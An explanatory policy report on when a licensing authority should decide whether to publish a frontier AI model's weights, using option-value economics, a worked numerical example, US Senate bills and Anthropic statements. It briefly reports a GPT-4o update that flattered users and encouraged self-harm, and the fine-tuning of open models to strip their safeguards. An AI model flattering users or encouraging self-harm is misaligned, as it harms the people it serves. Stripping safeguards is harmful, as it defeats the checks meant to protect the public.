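# When to decide on open weights: at training approval or after the trained model is evaluated

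## What open weights are and when their release can be decided

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output for any given input. Training starts with more or less random numbers and adjusts them, over weeks or months of computing, until the model predicts its training text well. The weights can be stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model or train it further to change its behavior. The file can be very large. The download page of *GLM-5.3*, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai published in the summer of 2026, lists 753 billion parameters, another word for weights.

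Most people who use AI never handle the weights. They have hosted access, which means they type into a website or their software sends requests to a provider's computers, and only the answers come back. Because every request passes through those computers, the provider can watch for misuse and limit how much anyone uses. It can also block a user at any time, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues note in *Beyond Release* (2025). Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the boundary between closed and open at the point where the public can download the weights. Past that point, the developer can no longer change the safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down.

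People often call such models "open source", but the label is usually inaccurate. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most public releases near the frontier, the highest capability reached so far, leave out the training data and the training code. These omissions hardly matter for the timing of a release decision, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model. Running an open model can still be expensive. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000, not counting the servers. Users without this hardware can rent an open model from a hosting company. The company may well monitor its customers, but the developer doesn't control the company.

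### From application to publication

The question of when to decide on release arises once an authority licenses large training runs, which no international body does today. Existing rules are national or regional, and partial. The European Union and California, as Zhang describes, require developers to document and disclose how they manage risk. Members of the US Congress have repeatedly proposed licensing only low-risk frontier models for open release, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay that opposes such restrictions. Zhang adds that government bodies have recognised limiting open release as one of the strongest safeguards available, but have no clear mechanism for doing it. Following one model through a licensing system therefore means imagining the licence and basing the other steps on actual practice.

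The developer first applies for permission to train. It can describe the computing power and data it will use, the intended uses and the planned safeguards. No model exists yet, so the authority must judge the application from the plan and the record of earlier models. The authority can attach conditions if it grants training approval, and this is the earliest point at which it could settle the release decision.

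Training follows, usually in two parts. A long first run on a very large body of text produces a base model. Shorter rounds of further training ("post-training") then teach it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and carry out tasks such as programming. When the model is finished, testers measure its dangerous abilities and try to break its safeguards. The authority can settle the release decision after seeing these results instead of at training approval. If the tests go well enough, the developer opens hosted access, perhaps to a few partners at first, and if it publishes the weights, it uploads them to a platform such as Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models.

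Tse and colleagues divide risk analysis in a similar way, though their framework is voluntary and involves no licence. Before development, they want developers to examine the choices that will shape a public model and that nobody can revise after release, such as what goes into the training data. Developers would then test the trained model before deployment, including altered versions that other people could make from it. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, has a stake in open release.

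Z.ai's GLM-5.3 went through the later steps without any authority taking part. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on 14 August 2026 the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing and strengthening. Vetted security partners examined the model first. Broader hosted access followed, and Z.ai published the weights after it had finished its evaluations.

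The same case shows that "before training" is ambiguous. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to post-training. The company also writes on the download page that hacking ability grew faster than it had expected as it scaled up post-training. If an authority had licensed only the first long training run, a release decision attached to that licence would have come before both models, and it would be unclear whether the decision bound both. A licensing rule has to specify which training counts and whether a commitment applies to later models that the developer builds on the same base.

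The later decision, too, could be made at more than one point. An authority could decide as soon as the laboratory tests are finished, or it could first allow hosted access for some months and then decide with evidence from real use.

### Four rules for the decision

An authority can combine these moments in ways that commit it more or less firmly. Four rules are easy to mix up, partly because two of them can lead to the same sentence on an application form.

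| Rule | What the developer settles at training approval | What test results can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Binding promise to withhold | The weights will stay private | Nothing about publication, though bad results can still delay or stop hosted access |
| Binding promise to publish | The weights will become public | Nothing about publication |
| Provisional plan | A stated intention to publish or to withhold | The plan itself, in either direction |
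| No decision until tests are in | Nothing | The whole question is open |

A developer that writes "we do not intend to publish the weights" could be describing a provisional plan or making a commitment to withhold them. The two have the same visible effect during training. If the tests turn out well and the developer would now like to publish, a provisional plan allows it to ask, while a commitment obliges it to keep the weights private however harmless the model looks.

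Plans to publish can be similarly ambiguous. *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (TechNode, 2026) reports that Z.ai said at launch that the weights would follow in two weeks, after additional safety evaluation. The date made this sound like a promise, but publication was to follow the tests, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that any outside party could have held the company to the date. The announcement is best read as a provisional plan. A binding promise to publish would be stranger, because the developer would have to publish even after alarming test results unless the contract made an exception for them. A government might demand such a promise in return for funding the training run, so that the public gets what it paid for. If the exception were broad enough, though, the promise would be no more binding than a provisional plan.

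Rules that forbid publication *until* the authority gives permission also cause confusion, because they keep weights private in the meantime and so resemble a withholding commitment. They belong in the table's last row because the developer has given nothing up and the authority has only postponed its decision. They are closer to a provisional plan, but a plan gives the authority something to examine at the start and the developer something to explain if it changes course.

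### Why publication cannot be undone

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that it was already widely available online.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights has a complete copy, which runs without any connection to the developer. They can upload it to another site (a mirror), pass it on privately or keep it on a disk, and deleting the original affects none of these copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it hosts, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered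 users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

Governments can also stop the use of a hosted model more easily than the use of published weights. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Such an order works because one company controls every copy in use. A state could forbid people to download or keep published weights, but it would have to find the copies to enforce the ban, and the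 ban would not apply outside its borders.

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to fix a flaw for all users at once, as it could if it only hosted the model. It can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees people will switch to it. The developer may not even learn of a flaw, because it cannot see what people do with their copies.

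Modified versions of a model are called derivatives. They include fine-tunes, which are trained further for a particular task; merges of several models; and quantized versions, which store the weights less precisely so that the model runs on smaller machines. The largest family descends from Qwen, the open models of the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its platform, against 82,506 for Google's models, and roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives were appearing each day, according to the passage that Constellation Research quoted. Hugging Face (2026) published its next report on 30 November, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告* (2026), gives the new figure as more than 170,000, about what growth at the earlier daily rate would produce.

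These counts are believable as a record of growth within one series, but they are of little use for comparing one series with another. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, as Fortune (2026) reported. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* contrasted that claim with Hugging Face's much lower count, and noted that Hugging Face's download figures leave out private deployments and models distributed elsewhere. Alibaba runs its own distribution platform. The AI Frontiers essay had already put Qwen at 160,000 derivatives in August 2025, more than Hugging Face counted a year later, so the sources are presumably counting different things.

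A derivative is not necessarily dangerous, and many are made for convenience, such as a compressed copy for a smaller machine. But Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and the original developer has no list of who runs them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that a safety test before release covers only one model file, and that no mechanism exists for testing the derivatives before people use them.

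Very large models seem to spread differently from smaller ones. In early September 2026, soon after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, the model's page showed 410,074 downloads over the previous month but only three fine-tunes and 37 quantized versions. These figures are very early, but few people own the machines to retrain 753 billion parameters, so copies of frontier models may multiply much faster than altered versions.

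Casper and colleagues accept that a model becomes much less accessible when services stop offering it. If the model needs a rack of expensive processors, withdrawal probably stops most casual users from running it. It does not stop a determined user who has the file and the hardware, and a licensing authority worries most about that user.

### What each commitment closes off

A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can recall weights that have already been released. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as one of the defining features of open-weight risk management. However, a closed model stays closed only while its owner keeps the weights secure, because a thief could leak them publicly, and the developer can release them later only if someone has kept a copy.

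Withholding the weights leaves a developer free to publish them later, unless it has irrevocably promised not to. A developer that makes such a promise gives up what economists call option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known.

Publication is permanent because copies of the weights remain in circulation, and no court or parliament can reverse that. A commitment to withhold the weights is permanent only because a law, licence or contract makes it so, and whoever can change that instrument can release the developer. How much choice the commitment removes depends on who holds that power and how hard it is to use. A commitment that the licensing authority can waive whenever the tests look good is in effect a provisional plan, but one that many governments must agree to waive may be nearly as final as publication.

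A binding promise to publish a model's weights is a legal obligation that the parties could still cancel before the release date if the tests went badly. Once the developer has uploaded the weights, cancelling the obligation cannot undo the release.

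## The case for deciding after the trained model is tested

The argument for deciding late starts from the fact that publication is permanent. When a developer applies to train a model, nobody knows how dangerous it will be. Once the model exists, testers can find out at least part of the answer. An authority that decides at training approval, whether to allow or forbid publication, cannot use what they find. Economists worked out this argument in the 1970s for the development of wild land. Their version can be used to calculate how much is lost by deciding early, and to identify when nothing is lost.

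### Irreversibility and learning

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who can either develop a piece of land irreversibly now or preserve it and choose again later, when the planner will know more about how much people will value the wilderness. They showed that the planner should require a larger benefit from development than a comparison of average costs and benefits would suggest, even if the planner is not averse to risk. Claude Henry (1974) reached the same result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and called it the irreversibility effect. He found that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average choose the irreversible course too often.

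A short formula captures the idea. Let B be the benefit of the irreversible step compared with not taking it. B depends on facts that the planner will learn only later. A planner who must decide today takes the step if B is positive on average, and otherwise leaves it. A planner who can wait takes the step only in the cases where B turns out to be positive. The difference between what the two can expect is the option value, which Arrow and Fisher called "quasi-option value":

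option value = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

Here E is the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes, and max is the larger of two numbers. The result is never negative, because a planner who waits can still do what they would have done at the start. It is zero if no possible news would change the decision. If every plausible test result would lead an authority to withhold a model's weights, the authority loses nothing by saying so before training begins.

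Waiting usually has a drawback too, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck (1994) show both effects in an example from their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $600 after costs, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773. The company gives up a year's sales by waiting, but it avoids owning a factory that would never earn back its cost.

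If the company waited a year and learned nothing, the investment would be worth about $545, so the delay itself costs about $55. Learning the price before deciding adds about $227. An authority that postpones a release decision faces the same trade-off. Users go without the weights for some months, and the authority has to learn enough from the tests to make up for that.

In Arrow and Fisher's model, the cautious choice is to leave land undeveloped, which keeps both options open. But a commitment to withhold model weights closes off publication, so it is closer to a legal covenant that forbids anyone ever to build on the land. The theory therefore counts against a binding promise to withhold as well as one to publish, though less if the promise is easy to cancel.

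The information also comes from a different source. Arrow and Fisher's planner learns simply because time passes, but learning much about a model requires testing it or letting customers try it through hosted access. Some evidence, such as what thousands of strangers manage to do with their own copies, appears only after the weights are published. This weakens the case for waiting, because the irreversible step is itself a way to learn. Testers can recover part of that evidence through adversarial fine-tuning, in which they retrain a copy as a hostile user might, but they cannot try everything the public would.

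### Economic models of AI deployment

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2023) applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may also cause a disaster, and society learns over time how likely the disaster is. If it happens, some industries that have adopted the technology cannot go back to the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman find that it is best to adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later. They also find that when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly.

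Their model describes how a technology spreads through an economy, and they did not design it for decisions about weights. But it helps explain why hosted access is so useful to an authority that wants to learn. The authority can widen that access step by step, which is roughly the gradual path that is best in the model, whereas publishing the weights gives everyone access at once.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, 2023) is less encouraging about testing. It studies developers whose algorithms may harm other people, when the amount of harm is highly uncertain. It finds that neither mandatory testing nor a requirement for regulatory approval is enough to produce the best outcome for society. If testing costs little, combining mandatory tests with liability for harm comes close to that outcome, even when the developer could not pay for all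 the damage.

This is a problem for anyone who would rely on the late decision alone, because liability works best when a court can connect the harm to the developer, and publishing the weights makes that harder. Someone injured with the help of a modified copy may be unable to find out which model it came from, let alone show that the original developer should have foreseen the modification. An authority that adopted Guerreiro and colleagues' remedy would probably have to write special liability rules for open weights.

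### A worked example

Invented figures, in arbitrary units, show how much the case for waiting depends on the quality of the tests. The units count gains and losses to everyone, including people who never use the model. Publishing a safe model is worth 100, and publishing a dangerous one is worth −900. Hosted access is worth 40 in either case, on the generous assumption that the provider's monitoring keeps even a dangerous model harmless. When the developer applies for training approval, the model has a 10% chance of turning out to be dangerous.

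A binding promise to publish is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0 on average, and a commitment to withhold is worth 40. An authority that waits for a perfect test can publish every safe model and keep every dangerous one on hosted access, which is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94 on average.

The formula gives the same answer. B, the benefit of publishing over hosting, is 60 for a safe model and −940 for a dangerous one. B averages −40, so an authority that had to decide at once would withhold the weights. If it can wait for the test results, it can publish in the nine cases out of ten where the model is safe and gain 60 each time. The option value is therefore 54, the difference between 94 and 40.

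No test is perfect. Suppose testers catch 80% of dangerous models and clear 90% of safe ones, and the authority publishes every model they clear. For 100 models, the average results would be as follows.

| Models | Test result | Decision | Value of each | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 safe | Cleared | Publish | 100 | 81.0 |
| 9 safe | Flagged | Hosted access only | 40 | 3.6 |
| 8 dangerous | Flagged | Hosted access only | 40 | 3.2 |
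| 2 dangerous | Cleared | Publish | −900 | −18.0 |
| All 100 | | | | 69.8 |

Deciding late is still worth 29.8 more than committing to withhold. The authority should therefore accept testing and delay only if their combined losses are no greater than that. Compared with a perfect test, the two missed models reduce the value by 18.8 and the nine false alarms by only 5.4, so improving the catch rate matters more here than reducing false alarms.

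Publishing gains 60 if the model is safe and loses 940 if it is dangerous, so it is better than withholding only if the chance of danger is below 6% (60 in 1,000). A model that has cleared the test in the table has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous (2 out of 83). If testers caught only about 48% of dangerous models, that chance would be 6%, and "publish if cleared" would be worth as much as withholding. If they caught fewer, it would be worth less.

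An authority that knew its test was that weak could ignore the result and withhold the weights, and would still get 40. It gets less only if the law requires it to publish whatever passes or if it trusts the test too much. Trusting the test too much seems more likely, since nobody knows how often a test would catch a kind of harm that has not yet happened.

The same test can also be good enough for one model and too weak for another. The test in the table affects the decision only if the chance that a model is dangerous, as estimated before testing, is between about 0.8% and 22%. Above that range, a clean result would still leave too much risk, and the model should stay on hosted access. Below it, the authority should publish even after a bad result, because most flagged models would be false alarms.

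The size of the possible loss matters as much. If the loss from publishing a dangerous model were more than about 2,390 instead of 900, the rule would again be worth less than 40. Someone who expects a frontier model to help a terrorist start a pandemic would put the loss far higher. For them, deciding late has little value until tests become much more accurate, so they would lose little by committing in advance to withhold the weights.

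The calculation so far assumes that the authority acts on the test result. But after training, the developer has spent its money and may have customers waiting, so the authority may allow release whatever the test shows. When it does, waiting is worth 0 on average, the same as a binding promise to publish. If this happens in more than about 43% of cases, the overall value of waiting falls below 40. Even with a perfect test, waiting loses its advantage if this happens in more than about 57% of cases.

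### Bills in the US Senate

Some American legislators have drafted rules that put the decision after testing. The most detailed is S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced it on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended. It covered general-purpose models, and models designed for fields such as biology or hacking, if their training used more than 10^26 computing operations and people in the United States could use them. It defined "deploy" as giving anyone outside the developer access to a model, "including by releasing an open source" model.

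The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office's staff would design a standard evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Before deploying a model, a developer would run the evaluation itself and submit the results with a written notice. The under secretary in charge could then open a review and would have to finish it within 90 days of accepting the notice. Reviewers would use a standard scoring guide to judge whether the developer had done enough to stop the model from producing dangerous material. If they found the developer had not, the under secretary could prohibit deployment.

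A refusal under S. 5616 would not have been final. The under secretary would have had to explain it, and the developer could then have submitted new material and demanded a second review within another 90 days, or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce. This fits the theory of irreversible choice quite well, because a mistaken refusal would have delayed the developer by some months and could have been corrected on review or appeal. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison, and other breaches would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day. Training would not have needed approval, but developers would have had to follow government standards for security and for reducing risks while they trained.

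The procedure had a serious gap for open weights, though. A developer had to evaluate its model and notify the office, and it could not deploy a model that the under secretary had prohibited, but no clause required it to wait while a review was under way. This might not matter much for a hosted model, because the developer could shut the service off after a prohibition. But a prohibition on day 90 would come too late if the weights had already been published. The Secretary of Commerce could have closed the gap with regulations on timing, which the bill allowed but did not require.

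The bill also gave the under secretary only one decision, whether to prohibit deployment, for both hosting a model and publishing its weights. Safeguards that work well on a provider's own computers may fail once users can retrain the model. An office that judged a model fit to host but not to publish would have had to treat these as two separate deployments, and the bill did not make clear whether clearance for one would cover the other.

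The senators' earlier framework had handled this better. Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed it in April 2024. The Office of Senator Jack Reed, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, described a plan for federal oversight of hardware, development and deployment, limited to the most advanced models. A developer would need a licence before deployment, and the licence's tier would determine how widely it could share the model. A low-risk model could be licensed for open release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers or to the public in a limited form. Because the authority would decide how much access to allow after looking at the finished model, it could keep the weights private without banning a useful service.

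The framework no longer had tiers when it became a bill. The Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, called the evaluation a "take-home test" and compared the review to that of CFIUS, the government committee that examines foreign takeovers of American companies for security risks. It also promised a "presumption of approval". That phrase describes the bill fairly, though it does not appear in the text, because the under secretary could choose not to open a review and the developer was free to deploy unless someone ruled against it.

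A presumption of approval is reasonable for a hosted service, which can start as a small trial that the provider can end at any time. For weights, it makes an irreversible choice the default. In the worked example, an untested model should stay on hosted access, since publishing it is worth 0 and hosting it is worth 40. If an overworked office approved half of all models for release without examining them, and applied the test in the table to the rest, the average value would be 34.9, which is lower than under a commitment to withhold the weights.

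In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) would keep models private by default. They want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively reduced, and they propose a range of access levels between fully open and fully closed. They too would decide after assessing the model, and they aim partly to keep safe openness possible later. Under their default, a harmless model may stay private because nobody has produced good enough evidence, which is a particular problem for small developers without money for extensive tests.

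A later U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, goes further than S. 5616 in requiring tests but makes less use of the results. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 29 September 2025, and Congress had not passed it by February 2026. It has the same computing threshold as S. 5616 and nearly the same definition of "deploy", which again includes open-source release. The Energy Department would run the tests, some of them classified, and its testers would try to break a model's safeguards with at least the skill they expect of real attackers. Developers would have to hand over the code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation.

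The Hawley-Blumenthal bill puts testing before publication but leaves the decision to the developer. It sets no pass mark, although Biometric Update, in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, described the arrangement as "pre-market approvals". The testers would give the developer a formal report, and a developer that had cooperated fully could publish the weights even after the worst possible result. The Energy Department would use the data to advise Congress on a permanent system, which could include licences. Test results have option value only if the decision-maker has a reason to act on them, and a developer that would bear little of the loss from a dangerous release has a weaker reason than the public does.

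The same article quotes Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, who called testing before deployment important but "not enough" and wanted developers to report harmful incidents afterwards. Reports about published weights come too late to change that release, though they can improve the next decision. Ho's point is a good reason to offer hosted access for a period before publishing any weights, so that some incidents happen while the developer can still respond.

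### Amodei's position on open weights

Among the heads of leading AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued most directly for a late decision. In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models, Anthropic published a statement in which Amodei said he had never wanted to ban open weights. He wrote that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, whether or not they come from China. He accepted that open weights may carry more risk than closed models, but wrote that whether they do, and whether anyone can reduce the risk, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance."

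Amodei would make the tests mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and exempt weaker ones built by startups and universities. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably does what its developers intend. Amodei is not confident that the results will favour openness. He doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers in biology, as supporters of open weights often argue it does in general, because a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. He wants tests to settle the question before release. Laboratory tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but it is harder to see how they could measure how quickly a country would respond to an epidemic, so part of the question would still require judgement.

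Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells hosted access and competes with free models. Critics had accused it of seeking a ban on open models to protect its business. The position in the statement would help the company less than a ban, because an open model that passed the tests could compete freely. But a demanding test that assumes users will remove every safeguard could keep most capable open models off the market without a formal ban.

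In November 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for legislation that lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of progress. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

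Neither Stanton's account of the five principles nor the summary by Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, includes a separate rule for open weights, and the phrase "commercial model releases" may not cover weights that a company gives away. The omission is probably not a deliberate exemption, because Amodei asked for the same tests for open and closed models in the July statement. A law based on the plan should define release as the two Senate bills do, with open publication named explicitly.

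The plan does involve the government before training ends. Parekh reads the testing and pacing principles together as "something close to a license to train", because an agency could stop a training run if a model's abilities were outpacing its safeguards. An agency with that power could also permit training only if the developer promised to withhold the weights. Neither account includes such a condition, and it would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that nobody should decide in advance how risky open models are.

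Keeping the choice open also requires keeping the weights secure until the decision is made. Stanton reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, partly to improve the security of its weights. Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. An authority that wants to decide after testing would have reason to require such security when it approves training, whatever it later decides about publication.

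## The case for deciding when training is approved

An authority that requires good security before approving training could also require a binding promise that the developer will never publish the weights. The developer would have to answer before spending its money, and the authority would get the answer while it could still refuse the whole project. However, the authority would be deciding without what it might have learned from testing the finished model.

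The best-known licensing and treaty proposals come close to this condition, but none makes it a central term. Anyone defending it has to combine arguments that economists, lawyers and AI safety groups have made for other purposes.

### Rules and discretion

In 1988 the economist Stanley Fischer explained why the case for binding central banks by rules had long looked weak. A central bank with a free hand could choose any good policy itself, so a rule seemed to add nothing. The option-value formula relies on the same reasoning.

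In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott found a flaw in this reasoning. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. If people build there anyway, its best option is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build. If the government could bind itself never to provide that protection, nobody would move in or need protection.

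Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if every decision is the best one available at the time, given what has already happened. They show that such a policy usually turns out worse than a rule fixed in advance, because the late decision-maker ignores how people behaved in anticipation of the decision. In a model with two periods, the effect that the late decision-maker leaves out is

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

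Here S is social welfare, π₂ is the government's later decision, and x₁ and x₂ are what people do in the first and second periods. X₁ and X₂ describe how people choose those actions. The first factor is how much the decision people expect changes their early behavior. The bracket is the value of that change to society, including its later effects. If people would behave the same whatever they expected, the term is zero and society loses nothing by letting the government decide later.

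AI developers have at least as much reason as house builders to anticipate official decisions. If they expect the authority to allow the release of finished models' weights, they will raise money for models meant for release, and may take less care over what those models learn. By the time the authority decides, the model exists, users are waiting for it, and refusing release will not recover the money spent on training. Release may then be the best remaining choice, even if the authority would never have approved training the model for open release.

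Kydland and Prescott's other example is patents, which governments promise to inventors. Once an invention exists, society would gain if everyone could copy it freely, but few people would invent anything if governments cancelled patents for that reason. A company whose business depends on publishing weights might likewise not train a model if the authority could refuse publication after training. *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause commentary on an American model bill, raises this worry about companies that build an expensive system and then cannot deploy it for hardly foreseeable reasons. An early decision, even a refusal, would spare them that outcome.

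Kydland and Prescott's argument is a reason to settle the criteria for publication before training, but it does not by itself justify settling the outcome then. They remark in a footnote that the argument also covers uncertainty, provided that the rule can depend on what people observe later. An authority could fix such a rule before training without knowing the result: "The developer may publish only if the model passes these tests, with these pass marks." Someone who wants to settle the outcome early must also argue that the tests are too weak to rely on, or that the authority will not apply them honestly.

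### Pressure after training

The second claim is about political pressure. Kydland and Prescott's argument does not depend on such pressure, since they assume a well-informed government whose goals everyone agrees on. A real authority faces a developer that has spent heavily, investors who want a return, and perhaps ministers who want a national success. All of them can point to a finished model, while the people it might harm do not know that they are the ones at risk.

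Recent American experience gives this claim only partial support. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises in the past two years. Governments have sometimes been firmer. Besides the export-licence order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI that month to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, so officials can delay or block a finished model. Both cases concerned closed models, though, and the government could relax its position later without losing anything. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for* (2026), the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for such models in August and declined to publish it. Officials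 can easily depart from unpublished criteria because nobody outside can tell when they have done so.

Pressure could also lead the authority to waive an early commitment. In the worked example, a late decision based on an imperfect test was worth 69.8 and a firm commitment to withhold was worth 40. Suppose that pressure makes the authority publish regardless of the test in 60% of cases, which are worth 0 on average. The late decision is then worth only 27.9. But if the authority also waives the commitment in 30% of cases, the commitment is worth 28, about the same as the late decision. An early rule helps only if it is much harder to set aside than a later judgement. A condition in a statute or treaty might be hard enough to set aside, as might one that only a different body could waive, but a clause that the licensing office can delete on request would not be.

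American law gives another reason to decide before training. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that courts are unlikely to find that a developer has a protected interest in a model that does not yet exist, but that the developer may begin to have one once it has spent money on development. The paper draws on *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), in which a university declined to renew a professor's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that the professor had no right to a hearing, because the contract promised nothing beyond the year. A training licence that rules out publication from the start would similarly leave the developer with little to claim. If the government instead refuses publication after the model is trained, it may owe the developer a hearing, and possibly compensation for the investment.

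The same analysis raises a legal problem for early refusals. Mark and Scher think the constitutional right to free speech probably does not cover weights, which are instructions to a machine, but they advise lawmakers to plan for the possibility that courts will disagree. If courts did, a licensing scheme would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. Justifying a refusal is harder before training, when the government has no test results to show a judge.

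### Leverage and the speed of publication

A large training run is hard to hide and easy to interrupt because it needs thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, usually in a few data centers that an authority can inspect. Publishing the trained model takes only a copy of its weights and an internet connection. At one byte per weight, the 753 billion weights of GLM-5.3 would fill about 750 gigabytes, which a ten-gigabit connection could send in roughly ten minutes. An employee could publish them from a country that doesn't restrict publication.

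Before training, the developer needs the authority's approval and has no model to publish. After training, it has a model it could publish and no longer needs that approval. The authority can still threaten fines, prison or the loss of future licences. These threats matter a great deal to a company that plans to stay in business, but less to one that is about to fail or to a state that has decided to leave the system.

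The authority's early leverage can get a developer to sign a promise, but it does not ensure that the developer will keep it two years later. The authority could use that leverage to retain some control, for example by requiring the developer to keep the weights in monitored data centers or to pay a large deposit that it forfeits if it publishes them. Without such terms, a developer that signed could upload the weights as quickly as one that had not.

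Reviewers also can't judge the application without knowing whether the developer plans to release the weights. If the weights will stay private, protection against theft is among the most important safeguards, and a plan to monitor users can count in the developer's favor. If the weights will be released, theft matters mainly until the release date, and the developer's monitoring ends then. But a plan that the developer can change with notice would give reviewers the same information, so this is a reason to require a declaration and only a weak reason to make it binding.

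### What licensing and treaty proposals require

The Center for AI Policy, in *Model Legislation* (2024), offered the US Congress one of the most detailed licensing plans, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. A developer of "high concern" AI systems would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, the possession of the weights and the deployment. According to *RTFB*, a commentary on the draft, officials would score a training application partly on the maximum abilities the developer intends, why those abilities are safe, and whether the developer has "a theory predicting" how abilities will develop. The developer would also need a plan for surprises, which could include halting the run. The commentary lists no requirement to choose between open and closed release at this stage.

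Section 8(k) of the draft applies the same criteria to open models as to other systems. It tells officials to weigh the benefits of open development against the risk that an open system might be "difficult or impossible to remove from the market". It also forbids automatic decisions in either direction. *RTFB* finds this hard to take seriously, because the criteria for deployment include tracing the system, keeping it out of countries without adequate laws, preventing dangerous modifications, and monitoring it with a view to shutting it down, and a developer that has published the weights can do none of these. The commentary adds that users could train away the model's good behavior, so an open model would fail five of the eight considerations.

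If that reading is right, a developer could work out before training that it would never get permission to publish a high-concern model. The bill would then have much the same effect as an early prohibition, without requiring developers to promise anything. The ban on automatic decisions weakens this effect, because it gives developers a reason to train the model and hope for an exception.

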